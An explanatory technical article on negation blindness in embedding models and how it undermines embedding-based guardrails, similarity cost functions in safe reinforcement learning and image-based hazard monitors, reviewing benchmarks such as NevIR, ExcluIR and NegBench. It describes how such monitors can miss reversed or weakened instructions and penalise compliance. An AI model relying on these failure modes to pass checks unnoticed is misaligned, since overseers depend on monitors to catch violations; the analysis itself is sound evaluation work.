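# Negation blindness in embedding models and its cost for safety constraints

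## What an embedding measures and where safety systems rely on it

An embedding model turns a text or an image into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings by comparing numbers. A search engine uses such a model to find documents on the same subject as a query. "Open the valve" and "do not open the valve" have the same subject, and many embedding models give them almost the same numbers. This weakness, called negation blindness, may do little harm in a search engine. It matters more when software uses the similarity of these numbers to decide whether to block a request, whether a robot has broken a rule, or whether a camera image shows danger. Researchers and companies have built systems of all these kinds.

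### From a text or image to a vector

An item's embedding, or vector, is a list of numbers. To produce one for a text, a neural network splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes numbers for each token based on the others. Models differ in how they reduce these to a single list for the whole text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, append a special token to the input and use the network's last internal state at that token, which gives 2,048 or 4,096 numbers depending on the size of the model. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, average the vectors of all tokens, which gives 384 numbers. Models embed images in a similar way, using patches of the picture in place of words, and recent models put several media into one vector space. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2*, released in April 2026, returns 3,072 numbers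 by default for text, images, audio or video. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers, and users rely on where a vector lies relative to other vectors.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_D v_D) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here D is the number of entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested eight text models and found that a sentence and its negation scored between 0.6 and 1, far from −1. Such high scores are possible because every dimension adds to the sum, so a dimension that tracks the word "not" contributes only one of hundreds or thousands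 of terms.

What closeness stands for depends on the training. Most embedding models owe their geometry to contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of non-matching pairs apart. The best-known case is CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in one space and that its developers introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) after training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In the account of CLIP in *Generative Models* (2026), each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes all N × N cosine similarities. N of these belong to true pairs. The training adjusts the model to raise them and to lower the other N² − N. If s_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

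−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where τ is a learned scaling factor, the "temperature". A mirror-image loss runs from captions to images, and the training minimises the average of the two.

This loss depends only on which caption belongs to which image. Training therefore pushes "a street with cars" and "a street with no cars" apart only if that difference often decides a match in the training data. Developers can strengthen this effect with "hard negatives", incorrect matches that closely resemble the correct one, as Li and colleagues do. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) still see a tension between this kind of training and negation, because the training pushes different content apart, while two statements that negate each other have nearly the same content.

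The human ratings that researchers use to check text models also tend to be higher for sentences that share a topic and details. On the scale Cao describes, 0 means different topics, 1 means complete equivalence, and the steps in between reflect how many details two sentences share. The scale has no step for contradiction. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share their topic and nearly all their words, so a model that rates them as fairly similar is roughly consistent with the scale.

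### Encoders and thresholds

CLIP is a dual encoder, which means it embeds the two items separately and connects them only through one similarity score. When both items are texts, such a model is also commonly called a bi-encoder. A cross-encoder takes both items as a single input, so it can relate each word of one to each word of the other, and outputs a score for the pair. Li and colleagues released a model of each type. Their cross-encoder receives a query, a document and an instruction to judge whether the document meets the query. It computes its score from the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

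The dual encoder is attractive because it needs less computation than a cross-encoder. An operator can embed a thousand rules once, store the vectors, and compare each new text with all of them by simple multiplication. A cross-encoder has to process every pair of rule and text from scratch.

The designer sets a threshold, and the system treats two items as a match when their score is above it. Designers usually choose the threshold empirically. *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (2026), which tests whether two texts have the same author, uses the cosine threshold with the best F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) on validation examples. In a filter that blocks anything resembling a bad example, raising the threshold causes more misses but fewer false alarms.

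### Four things that "negation" covers

The simplest form of negation is the denial of a fact. "The valve is not open" is true exactly when "the valve is open" is false, and an operator who mistakes the first for the second may start a pump against a closed line. Often the hazard is that something is missing. *Absence is Presence* (2026) deals with these cases in images, for example a worker without a helmet.

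In an exclusion query, the user wants one thing without another, as when a drone operator searches camera frames for "flat field without people". Petcu and colleagues describe exceptions as set subtraction, in which a set E is removed from the set S of all candidates. Exclusion differs from denial because everything that remains also satisfies the broader request for S. A search that ignores the exception therefore returns plausible results with the unwanted ones mixed in. Instructions to robots can have the same structure. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) gives the example "place any food except the chips on the plate". If the person eating is allergic to the chips, the exception is the most important part of the instruction.

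A prohibition forbids an act or state, as in "do not enter the lava", a rule for a simulated agent in a grid world. It is neither true nor false. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, being obligatory does not make something true, as *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) notes. The agent's position therefore cannot be inferred from the rule, and somebody has to compare the rule with what the agent does. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a prohibition as the negation of a permission and distinguishes it from the negation of an obligation. For example, "you must not open the valve" forbids opening it, but changing "must" to "need" makes the sentence mean only that opening it is not required.

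Permission with exceptions has the form "only A is allowed", which forbids everything except A, often without any word like "not". For example, a company may want its customer chatbot only to summarise documents. Since nobody can list everything this forbids, a similarity-based system can only compare a request with examples of A and refuse it if it is too far from them. The negation is then part of the program's decision rule rather than the text that the model embeds.

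A model may cope with one of these and fail at another, so a good result on denied facts is weak evidence about prohibitions.

### Negation blindness and its two possible causes

Negation blindness is the failure of a similarity score, and of decisions based on it, to change as they should when a statement's polarity is reversed. Polarity is whether a statement affirms or denies its content. How much the score should change depends on its use. Someone who sorts news reports by topic wants "the plant leaked" and "the plant did not leak" in the same folder, so a score that hardly changes works well. In an alarm, which has to distinguish the two sentences, the same score is a defect. A small change in the right direction doesn't fix this if both sentences stay on the same side of the alarm's threshold.

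In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two possible causes of negation blindness. The vector may lack the polarity signal, a failure of representation, or it may contain the signal but with too little effect on the similarity score to matter, which they call a failure of execution. Their tests of CLIP point mainly to a failure of execution.

An embedding can encode a negation that barely affects the similarity score, as a toy example with two-number vectors shows. Let the first number stand for the topic and the second for polarity, and put "the valve is open" at (10, 1) and "the valve is not open" at (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is (100 − 1) / 101, or about 0.98, which is almost the score of two identical sentences, even though the second number still gives the polarity exactly. If both sentences were at (10, 0) instead, the score would be 1 and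 no later step could recover the "not" from the vectors. A designer can handle the first case by using the same model's vectors differently, but the second requires a different encoder or a component that uses the original text.

### Where safety systems make the comparison

All the safety systems discussed here compare a rule or a description of danger with what is happening, then act based on how close the two are.

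An embedding-based guardrail filters what users send to a language model, or what the model sends back. In the simplest design, the operator writes a list of forbidden example prompts, and the filter blocks any request whose embedding is close enough to one of them. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail*, part of a commercial gateway for AI services, works this way and can also do the reverse, allowing only requests that resemble an approved example. Other guardrails replace the list with a small classifier trained on embeddings of harmful and harmless prompts. In one version of the filter by Ahmed and colleagues, the classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Unlike plain cosine similarity, which has no learned weights, such a classifier can in principle put a large weight on a dimension that tracks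 polarity, if the encoder has one and the training examples make it useful.

Learned cost functions are used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In the safe variant, the agent must also keep its total cost below a budget, and the cost function defines when it has violated a constraint and by how much. Writing such a function for every constraint takes expert work, so Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, let people state the constraint in ordinary language. They embed the constraint and a text description of the agent's situation, then assign a cost of 1 if the cosine similarity between the two exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. They reason that an observation similar to the constraint very likely means the agent has done something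 undesired.

A similarity-based monitor flags when a running system's state or output is close to a description of danger. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) compare each camera frame from a simulated racing car with danger captions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and average the similarities. They feed the resulting danger score back into training, so the monitor also serves as a cost function. The design assumes that similarity to language about danger indicates danger. The same researchers test this assumption in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026).

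### What a matcher without polarity gets right and wrong

Suppose a matcher treats similarity to a rule as a violation, following the reasoning of Lou and colleagues, and gives the same score whether a text affirms or negates an act. It will then flag any text that mentions the act in the rule. The table shows what this matcher would do with one rule that forbids an act and one that requires an act. The entries follow from the matcher's design and are not measurements.

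| | The act occurs | The act does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule forbids the act** ("Do not enter the lava") | "The agent entered the lava." Alarm: correct, by luck | "The agent did not enter the lava." Alarm: false |
| **Rule requires the act** ("Wear a helmet") | "The worker is wearing a helmet." Alarm: penalises compliance | "The worker is not wearing a helmet." Alarm: correct, by luck |

The matcher correctly raises an alarm for the agent in the lava only by luck, because the "not" in the rule has no effect. An encoder fully sensitive to polarity would place "do not enter the lava" nearer to "the agent did not enter the lava" than to "the agent entered the lava". The decision rule "similar means violated" would then penalize the obedient agent and not the disobedient one. Lou and colleagues reduce this reliance on luck by having a language model first condense the rule to the entity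 or behaviour it prohibits. If the condensed rule contains no "not", this removes one source of error, but the encoder can still miss a "not" in the description of the agent's situation.

How often the errors in the table occur depends on the texts and the rules. In both of Lou and colleagues' test environments, the constraint names a terrain or an object to avoid, so their results apply to the upper row of the table and don't test requirements. If the software that describes the situation mentions only what is happening, it never produces sentences like "the agent did not enter the lava", and a negation-blind matcher can look accurate. Incident logs and chat messages are more likely to contain such sentences, since people often write down what they avoided or refused to do. When the rule is a requirement, omissions also cause errors, because a report that never mentions the helmet raises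 no alarm even if the worker isn't wearing one.

A designer can try to fix the lower row by reversing the decision for requirements, so that the alarm goes off when the text does *not* resemble "wear a helmet". The worker with a helmet then passes, but so does the worker without one, because "the worker is not wearing a helmet" resembles the rule just as closely. This replaces a false alarm with a missed violation, which is the worse error in most safety settings. Filters built on "only A is allowed" carry the same risk, since they let through whatever lies near A.

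Moving the threshold does not help much either. If a sentence scores 0.93 against a rule and its negation scores 0.91, only a threshold between those two scores separates them. For another rule, the gap may lie around 0.78, or the negation may score higher.

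## Controlled tests of text embeddings

In a controlled test of negation blindness, researchers reverse the polarity of a text, leave most of the rest unchanged, and measure how the similarity score changes. In some tests, they check whether the model places a sentence closer to its negation or to a paraphrase. In others, they give a search model a query and two documents that differ in a negation, and check which document it ranks first.

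### Negations against paraphrases

Cao compared negations with paraphrases on sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, a standard collection for measuring how similar two sentences are in meaning. Crowdworkers had rated the similarity of each pair, and Cao rescaled their ratings to run from 0 to 1. A software tool then made a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair by adding a negation to the verb or deleting one. Cao tested eight models from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families, which had between 109 million and 560 million parameters and had done well on MTEB, a popular benchmark for embedding models.

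One of the originals is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and its paraphrase is "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Human raters scored their similarity at 0.96. The model gte-base-en-v1.5 gave them a cosine similarity of 0.82, but gave the original and its negation 0.94. A filter that uses this model and accepts every text scoring at or above a threshold against the original therefore can't accept the paraphrase without also accepting the negation. At a threshold of 0.80 it accepts both, at 0.90 it accepts only the negation, and at 0.95 it rejects both. Cao ran this example on nine models. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase on eight of them, by 0.03 to 0.12, and multilingual E5 gave both 0.95.

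Cao then grouped the pairs by human rating and counted how often the negated copy was closer to the original than the partner was, averaged over the models. For partners rated between 0 and 0.2, the negated copy was closer in 99.27% of pairs. This result is the least troubling, because these partners have little in common with the original and a search engine should place them further away than a negation. Results were similar for ratings between 0.2 and 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.8, where the partner roughly matches the original but differs in some information, the negated copy was closer in 51.57% of pairs, so negating a sentence changed its embedding about as much as altering some of its details.

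In the top group, with ratings from 0.8 to 1, the partner was closer in 77.25% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so negation affects the scores. Still, the models ranked a sentence with the opposite meaning above one with nearly the same meaning in more than a fifth of cases. Cao also reports 77.25% as the models' average on a separate test portion of the benchmark, so the figure may come from that portion rather than the training portion used for the other groups. Individual models ranged from 72.55% to 83.64% on the test portion.

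The raw scores also differ between models. Even for the pairs that people rated lowest, the E5 models gave scores between 0.6 and 1, while most other models gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8. An operator who replaces one model with another therefore has to set the threshold again.

Cao also used a harder benchmark, SemAntoNeg, which combines negation with antonyms. The model has to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates, which requires placing phrases like "not closed" near "open". The eight models averaged 58.64%, while two older baseline models averaged 33.32%, about the same as guessing (33.3%). Three newer models built on large language models scored 55.03%, 58.52% and 81.78%. The last two both have about 7 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the gap between them.

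### Shared words as a rival explanation

A negated copy shares almost all its words with the original, while a paraphrase usually shares far fewer. A model that only counted shared words would therefore also place the negation closer. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this difference with the Jaccard index, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If negating the polar-bear sentence adds only "not", the two versions share seven of eight words, an index of 0.88. The paraphrase shares five of ten, an index of 0.5. The gap is much wider in Frias's own texts, where the index is about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for complete rewordings.

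To separate meaning from wording, Frias built four variants of each of 20 base texts. Two variants agree with the base text and two reverse its meaning. In each case, one variant uses similar words and the other uses different words. The results are AUC values, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores above a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings, so 50% is chance.

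Frias first compared only reversals worded similarly to the base text with agreements worded differently, which is how such texts usually occur. In 13 of 18 combinations of task and model configuration, the AUC was exactly 0%, and in the rest it was at most 4%, so the reversal almost always scored higher than the agreement. When Frias held word overlap constant, the AUC ranged from 44% to 81.5%. In the most direct comparison, between reversals and paraphrases that share equally many words with the base text, AUC reached 79% to 90% for the two best models, which belong to the BGE and mxbai families that Cao also tested.

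Shared words therefore probably explain part of what Cao measured, and the better models do register a reversal when wording is equal. The evidence for this is thin, with ten base texts per task and a confidence interval of 73% to 100% for the 90% figure. The finding also doesn't help much in choosing a threshold, because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but often restate it in new words, so a filter in real use has to work with the unbalanced comparison. The best threshold in Frias's tests also shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 between close and distant wording, and the similarity score alone doesn't determine which threshold to apply.

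Shared words don't explain every case either. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about university grants, encoded with the SONAR model. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. Both edits keep nearly all the words, but the negation moved the vector less even though it reverses the meaning. This is only one example, and any small edit has little weight in such a long sentence.

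### Ranking documents that differ in a negation

People can disagree about how similar a sentence and its negation are, but a search query determines which document is correct. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) presents a benchmark built on this idea. The paper opens with a dangerous result from Google Search. For a query about what to do after a seizure, Google displayed a list that included holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The University of Utah web page it came from listed these as things *not* to do.

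NevIR contains 2,556 pairs of documents. Weller and colleagues took paragraphs with a negation from an existing dataset, together with versions in which human editors had undone the negation or changed what it applies to. The documents are about 115 words long, and the two in a pair typically differ in five to ten words. In one pair, both documents report that cheaper steel alloys replaced nickel in coins, but the first excludes the United States and Canada and the second includes them. Crowdworkers wrote one query for each document, here asking which countries did not replace nickel and which did. The queries could not use words that occur in only one of the documents, so a model can hardly find the right document by matching words. A simple word-matching method gets only 2% of the pairs right.

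A pair counts as correct only if the model ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ordering gets each query right half the time, and so gets a quarter of the pairs right. A negation-blind model does worse than random. Incidental differences in wording give one document a slightly higher score, this document comes first for both queries, and the pair fails. For a bi-encoder, the condition for success is easy to state. Let q₁ and q₂ be the vectors of the two queries and d₁ and d₂ those of the matching documents, all of length 1. The model gets the pair right only if

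q₁ · (d₁ − d₂) > 0 and q₂ · (d₁ − d₂) < 0

If the two queries have almost the same vector, both products usually have the same sign, and the model fails.

In 2023, none of the nine bi-encoders scored above 12%. Weller and colleagues also found that the vectors of the two documents in each pair were nearly identical. ColBERT, a late-interaction model that keeps a separate vector for every token and matches query tokens with document tokens, scored 19.7%. Cross-encoders scored between 22.4% and 50.6%. Three people who ranked a sample of ten pairs made no mistakes.

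These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated most of the tests with nearly the same results and added newer models. The table gives the best score for each type of model in the two studies.

| Type of model | Weller and colleagues, 2023 | van den Elsen and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (weighted words) | 8.7% | 9.9% |
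| Bi-encoder | 11.1% | 39.0% |
| Late interaction | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| Cross-encoder | 50.6% | 65.2% |
| Listwise reranking by a language model | not tested | 77.3% |
| Random order | 25% | 25% |

GritLM is an outlier among the new bi-encoders, although it succeeded on only 39.0% of pairs. Most of the others improved only a little, even though many of them build on language models with billions of parameters. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6% and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct 19.0%, both below chance. GritLM can generate text as well as embed it, and van den Elsen and colleagues suggest that this may help. The underlying language model does not explain the score on its own, because another bi-encoder built on a Mistral model of the same size scored 19.7%.

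In listwise reranking, a language model receives the query and the candidate documents in one prompt and outputs their order, without computing a similarity score. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved the 77.3% in the table, and GPT-4o scored 70.1%, or 76.9% with five worked examples in the prompt. Small language models did much worse, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 11.4%. Some of the best models' errors involve more than negation. One query, for example, is about whether an event was officially organised, and the documents differ in whether the exhibitions were formal or informal. The language models in this test date from early 2025 or before, so current ones probably come closer to the human score. Language models also need far more computation than a bi-encoder, which limits them to reordering a short list that a faster method has already found.

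van den Elsen and colleagues criticise the benchmark in two respects. Its paired score doesn't seem to track the usual measures of ranking quality. NevIR also lacks a baseline for how well each model handles the same kind of text without negation, so unfamiliar material may account for part of a low score.

### Newer encoders on documents with a reversed claim

In October 2026, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues tested more recent embedding models in *Coverage Under Contradiction*. They had a language model rewrite one claim in each document into its opposite, which produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. They compared the two versions' scores for a search query on the document's topic, using only pairs in which both reached the top 1,000 results. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 56.0% of pairs, and a small jina-embeddings-v5 model did so in 52.2%. BM25, a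 classical method that matches and weights words, scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, and in 83.9% of those where the edit changed less than 2% of the text.

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that the two embedding models cannot reliably tell a document from its negated version. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The queries ask about a topic and need not favour either version of a claim, so a model could score near 50% without making a mistake. BM25 may favour the original partly because the edit removed query words. The size of the score difference is more informative. Its median was about 0.01 for both embedding models, so reversing a claim hardly changed how well a document matched the query.

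The edits were imperfect. Two human checkers reviewed a sample of 120 pairs. One judged that 88% of the edited documents no longer supported the original claim, and the other put the figure at 58%. Some of the small score differences may therefore come from documents that still partly support the claim.

### Queries that exclude something

In *ExcluIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 3,452 exclusion queries, such as a request for science-fiction films from 2019 besides "Avengers: Endgame". They took pairs of related documents and had ChatGPT write a query relevant to both, then add a phrase refusing information from one of them. Seventeen workers checked and corrected a sample of 4,000 queries and discarded those they could not repair. The main measure, "right rank", is the share of queries for which the wanted document ranks above the excluded one. Random ranking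 would score 50%, and Zhang and colleagues give human performance as 100%.

Training data made a large difference. Neural search models that Zhang and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, the source of the documents, scored between 51% and 57%. The same types of model scored between 57% and 68% after training on Natural Questions, which has more varied queries. Zhang and colleagues believe that Natural Questions contains more exclusion queries, which would explain the improvement. Larger models did not consistently do better unless the training data included many exclusions.

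The ranking of model types also changed. ColBERT had beaten the older bi-encoders on NevIR, but after training on Natural Questions it reached only 60.0% on ExcluIR, while the two best bi-encoders reached about 68%. ColBERT matches individual tokens, so when a query names an item to exclude, that name matches the unwanted document and raises its score. Designers therefore can't predict a model's results on one of these benchmarks from its results on the other.

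*E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) proposes a remedy that works outside the encoder, but first tests four current embedding models, unmodified, on ExcluIR's full collection of 90,406 documents. Every model ranked the wanted document in the top five for about 94% of queries. The excluded document was also in the top five for 87.9% of queries with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 88.6% with text-embedding-3-large, and 72.8% and 73.6% with the two Qwen3-Embedding models. Each developer's larger model returned the excluded document slightly more often than its smaller one.

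This measure is stricter than right rank, because an excluded document in fifth place counts as a violation even if the wanted document comes first. It suits systems that pass the first few results to a language model, since any excluded document among them becomes part of the model's input.

### Which kinds of negation the tests cover

Petcu and colleagues divide negation by how a text expresses it. Their taxonomy includes the word "not", exclusion with words like "except", prefixes and suffixes ("unhappy"), words with a negative meaning ("refuse", "lack"), quantifiers ("all" and "none") and pairs of antonyms ("fast" and "slow"). They used a language model to sort NevIR and ExcluIR into these kinds. On texts whose kind was already known, the method had a balanced accuracy of about 87%, so the counts below are approximate.

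| How the text expresses negation | NevIR (225 validation pairs) | ExcluIR (3,452 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| "No", "not", "none" | 79 | 189 |
| Exclusion ("besides", "except") | under other kinds | 2,820 |
| Prefix or suffix ("un-", "-less") | 54 | under other kinds |
| Word with a negative meaning ("refuse", "avoid") | 44 | 113 |
| Other kinds | 17 | 32 |
| No negation found | 31 | 297 |

The two benchmarks hardly overlap. Petcu and colleagues also looked at ExcluIR queries in the "not" and negative-word groups and found that these were exclusions in different words, such as a query that asks for information "while avoiding any mention" of a person's role. The small overlap fits van den Elsen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a bi-encoder on either benchmark did not improve its results on the other.

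To cover the remaining kinds of negation, Petcu and colleagues generated two datasets with a language model. On one of them, all bi-encoders except Sentence-T5 did poorly on every kind of negation, while most cross-encoders did well. Exclusions with "besides" or "except" differed significantly from all other kinds and were much harder. Human annotators got only about 66% of the pairs right, compared with 100% in the small check of NevIR, so many of the generated items are probably ambiguous. The differences between types of model are therefore more trustworthy than the scores. The taxonomy also leaves out some difficult cases, such as understatement ("not bad") and sentences where it is unclear which words the "not" applies to.

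The taxonomy has no category for prohibitions. A rule like "do not enter the lava" would presumably fall under "not", together with statements such as "the agent did not enter the lava", although only the statement can be true or false. NevIR and the datasets by Petcu and colleagues consist of factual questions and passages that answer them. Weller and colleagues begin with seizure advice that is a list of prohibitions, but their benchmark doesn't test such lists separately.

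Frias comes closest to testing prohibitions. One of the two tasks in the balanced set is to decide whether a constraint survives rewriting. With word overlap held constant, the two best models reached AUCs of 79% and 82% on this task. Frias also tested altered instructions on the encoder of a deployed filter that raises an alarm when the similarity between an instruction and its rewritten version falls below 0.60. The instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and a version beginning with "Administer" had a similarity of 0.9608.

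This encoder was worse at detecting weakened instructions than negated ones. In two sets of altered instructions, the AUC for telling a negated instruction from a faithful rewording was 43% and 44%, slightly below chance. For instructions weakened by changing "must" to "should", it was 0% and 12.5%. In the first set, every weakened instruction was closer to its original than any faithful rewording was to its own. Frias did not balance word overlap in these sets, so shared words probably account for part of the result. The change still matters in a safety rule, because "should" can turn a binding requirement into a recommendation.

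Frias compares one instruction with another in all these cases. The safety systems described earlier instead compare a rule with a user's request or a description of what an agent has done, and none of the benchmarks above tests that comparison.

According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Elkins and Chun tested language models that answer in text and found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. These figures don't apply to embedding models, which produce vectors rather than judgements.

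### Is a high score for a negated pair an error?

One objection to Cao's study is that the models did what they should. The human ratings mainly track shared topic and details, and all eight models' scores correlated well with them (0.84 to 0.89). If similarity means what these ratings measure, a score of 0.94 for a negated pair may be high but is not a mistake about meaning.

The objection is right about the definition, and Cao makes much the same point. The negated copies scored about as high as partners rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and a rating of 0.6 means the sentences are roughly equivalent but differ in important information, which arguably describes a negation. But partners rated above 0.8 are at least mostly equivalent to the original, so by the same scale they should be closer to it than the negation is. In more than a fifth of those pairs they weren't, which is an error even by the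 objection's own standard. The objection also doesn't apply to NevIR or ExcluIR, where the query determines which document is right.

The main problem arises when somebody uses the score to make a decision. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) distinguishes searching for relevant content from checking whether two texts express the same proposition. The second task requires rejecting texts with nearly the same words but a different meaning, including those that differ in a negation. The same threshold rule can be used for both tasks, but a correct result for one may be an error for the other. A monitor that records a violation whenever a report is close to its rule treats closeness of topic as proof that the rule applies. This is a mistake even if the embedding model agrees perfectly with human similarity ratings.

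Cao points out that tasks need different trade-offs between topic and negation, so no single definition of similarity would suit every use. Some newer models accept an instruction that describes the task, which could in principle let a user ask for more weight on negation. Cao tested four such models on SemAntoNeg, and only two did better than other models of similar size.

A safety system can still use similarity to find rules that might be relevant to a text. Weller and colleagues consider current bi-encoders potentially adequate for a first search that doesn't need to handle negation precisely, because these models retrieve similarly worded texts with or without a "not". A second component would then have to examine the selected rule and the text together before the system blocks a request or records a violation.

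## Controlled tests of models that match images and text

Text models scored a sentence and its negation alike partly because the two share words. Tests with images avoid this problem because an image contains no words. But a model that responds only to the things a caption mentions will still match the caption "no dog" to pictures of dogs. Several groups have tested CLIP and similar dual encoders for this error.

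### How NegBench works

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues built the broadest of these tests, NegBench, for *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025). The benchmark has about 79,000 items based on photographs, videos, chest X-rays and computer-generated pictures. For each photograph, they listed objects it shows and objects that are absent but often appear in similar scenes, such as a fork in a kitchen. They then wrote captions from templates and had a language model rephrase them to sound natural.

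In the retrieval task, the model searches a set of images for the one that matches a description. Each description is a caption from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, with an added statement that some object is missing. One query describes pie-making at a table and a person beside a wall of pots and pans, and adds that there is no fork. The score, recall@5, is the share of queries where the model's top five results include the captioned photograph.

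In the multiple-choice task, the model receives one image and four captions, and its answer is the caption with the highest similarity score. The table shows a question about a photograph of a person, with the captions shortened.

| Caption | True? | Objects it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| A person, but no fork | Yes | Person (visible), fork (missing) |
| A fork, but no person | No | Person (visible), fork (missing) |
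| A fork | No | Fork (missing) |
| No person | No | Person (visible) |

A model that ignored negation would choose a caption based on the last column. It would probably choose the wrong caption, "no person", because that is the only one in which everything mentioned appears in the photograph.

### Results on photographs

In the retrieval task, recall@5 for the original CLIP fell from 54.8% with ordinary captions to 48.0% with added negations. Losses were larger on pairs of generated images that differ by a single object, where NegCLIP, a CLIP variant trained to follow how the parts of a sentence combine, lost 23.0 points.

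The multiple-choice results were worse. Random guessing scores 25%, and the highest score in Alhamoud and colleagues' main comparison was 39%, for the original CLIP on COCO. Larger versions of CLIP, with up to 632 million parameters instead of 86 million, did no better, nor did two newer dual encoders, SigLIP and AIMV2. Alshehri and colleagues later tested SigLIP 2, which scored 27.2% on the same task. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports 35.3% for LongCLIP and 28.4% for SmartCLIP, two variants that accept longer captions.

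An appendix to the NegBench paper lists lower totals, including 16.3% for the original CLIP on COCO, and doesn't explain the difference. The 39% figure is more credible because Alshehri and colleagues report 39.3% for the same model and task.

Overall accuracy combines very different results for different types of question. On VOC2007, another collection of photographs, CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the right caption was affirmative, but only 3% when it was purely negative. Random guessing would get about 25% of the negative ones right. CLIP-like models instead tended to choose captions that negated a visible object, like "no person" in the table. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias, because the models treat a negated caption much like an affirmative one.

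The split also makes the 39% less impressive. The correct caption is affirmative for about a third of the questions, so a model could score 33% by answering only those correctly.

### Medical images and faces

For the medical part of NegBench, Alhamoud and colleagues tested two dual encoders trained on biomedical images, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, on 690 chest X-rays. In the control task, the model chose between a caption saying that the image shows lung opacity (a hazy or white area) and one saying that it shows atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). In the negation task, it chose between a caption saying that the image shows lung opacity and one saying that it does not. Accuracy was 15.8 points lower in the negation task for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points lower for CONCH.

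These drops may not be due to negation alone. The negation task requires deciding whether a finding is present at all, which could be harder than the control task of telling two findings apart, even without a "not". CONCH was also designed for pathology, which mostly uses microscope images of tissue, so chest X-rays are outside its speciality.

The experiment measured how well the models match captions to images, so any harm to patients is inferred. Zewe's *Study shows vision-language models can't handle queries with negation words* illustrates the risk with a hypothetical radiologist who searches for patients with swollen tissue but no enlarged heart. If the model returns patients with both, the likely diagnosis changes. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author of the NegBench study, told Zewe that people shouldn't use these models in many of the ways they do now without intensive evaluation.

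Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, ran a similar two-caption test on photographs of faces. For each of 40 attributes, such as wearing glasses, they paired a caption that says the person has the attribute with one that denies it by adding "not". A large version of CLIP averaged 60.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the attributes, such as "attractive", are matters of opinion, so negation doesn't explain all of the shortfall.

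### CC-Neg and NegRefCOCOg

*Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) introduced CC-Neg, a set of 228,246 images, each with a true caption and a false one that denies something in the picture. For example, the true caption describes a woman walking her dog on the beach, and the false one describes her walking there without it. CLIP gave the true caption the higher score in 66.4% of cases. BLIP and FLAVA, two other models that match images and text, did so in 63.5% and 60.8%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

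Unlike NegBench, CC-Neg also measures how a caption's complexity affects accuracy. Accuracy fell as captions described more things, and came close to chance for every model except CLIP. Among negation words, CLIP and BLIP were most accurate with "no", and FLAVA with "without".

Park and colleagues object that the negated caption in CC-Neg is always false. A program that ignored the image and rejected every caption containing "no", "not" or "without" would get a perfect score. CC-Neg can therefore test whether a model rejects false negated captions, but not whether it accepts true ones.

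Their own benchmark, NegRefCOCOg, reverses the task by giving the model one phrase with a negation and having it choose between two sections of a photograph. The 440 phrases come from a collection in which people described one object so that others could pick it out from similar ones, as in "a man with a beard not riding an elephant". Both sections show the same type of object, so recognising the object isn't enough. The phrases also negate actions and attributes, whereas NegBench's photograph tasks focus on missing objects.

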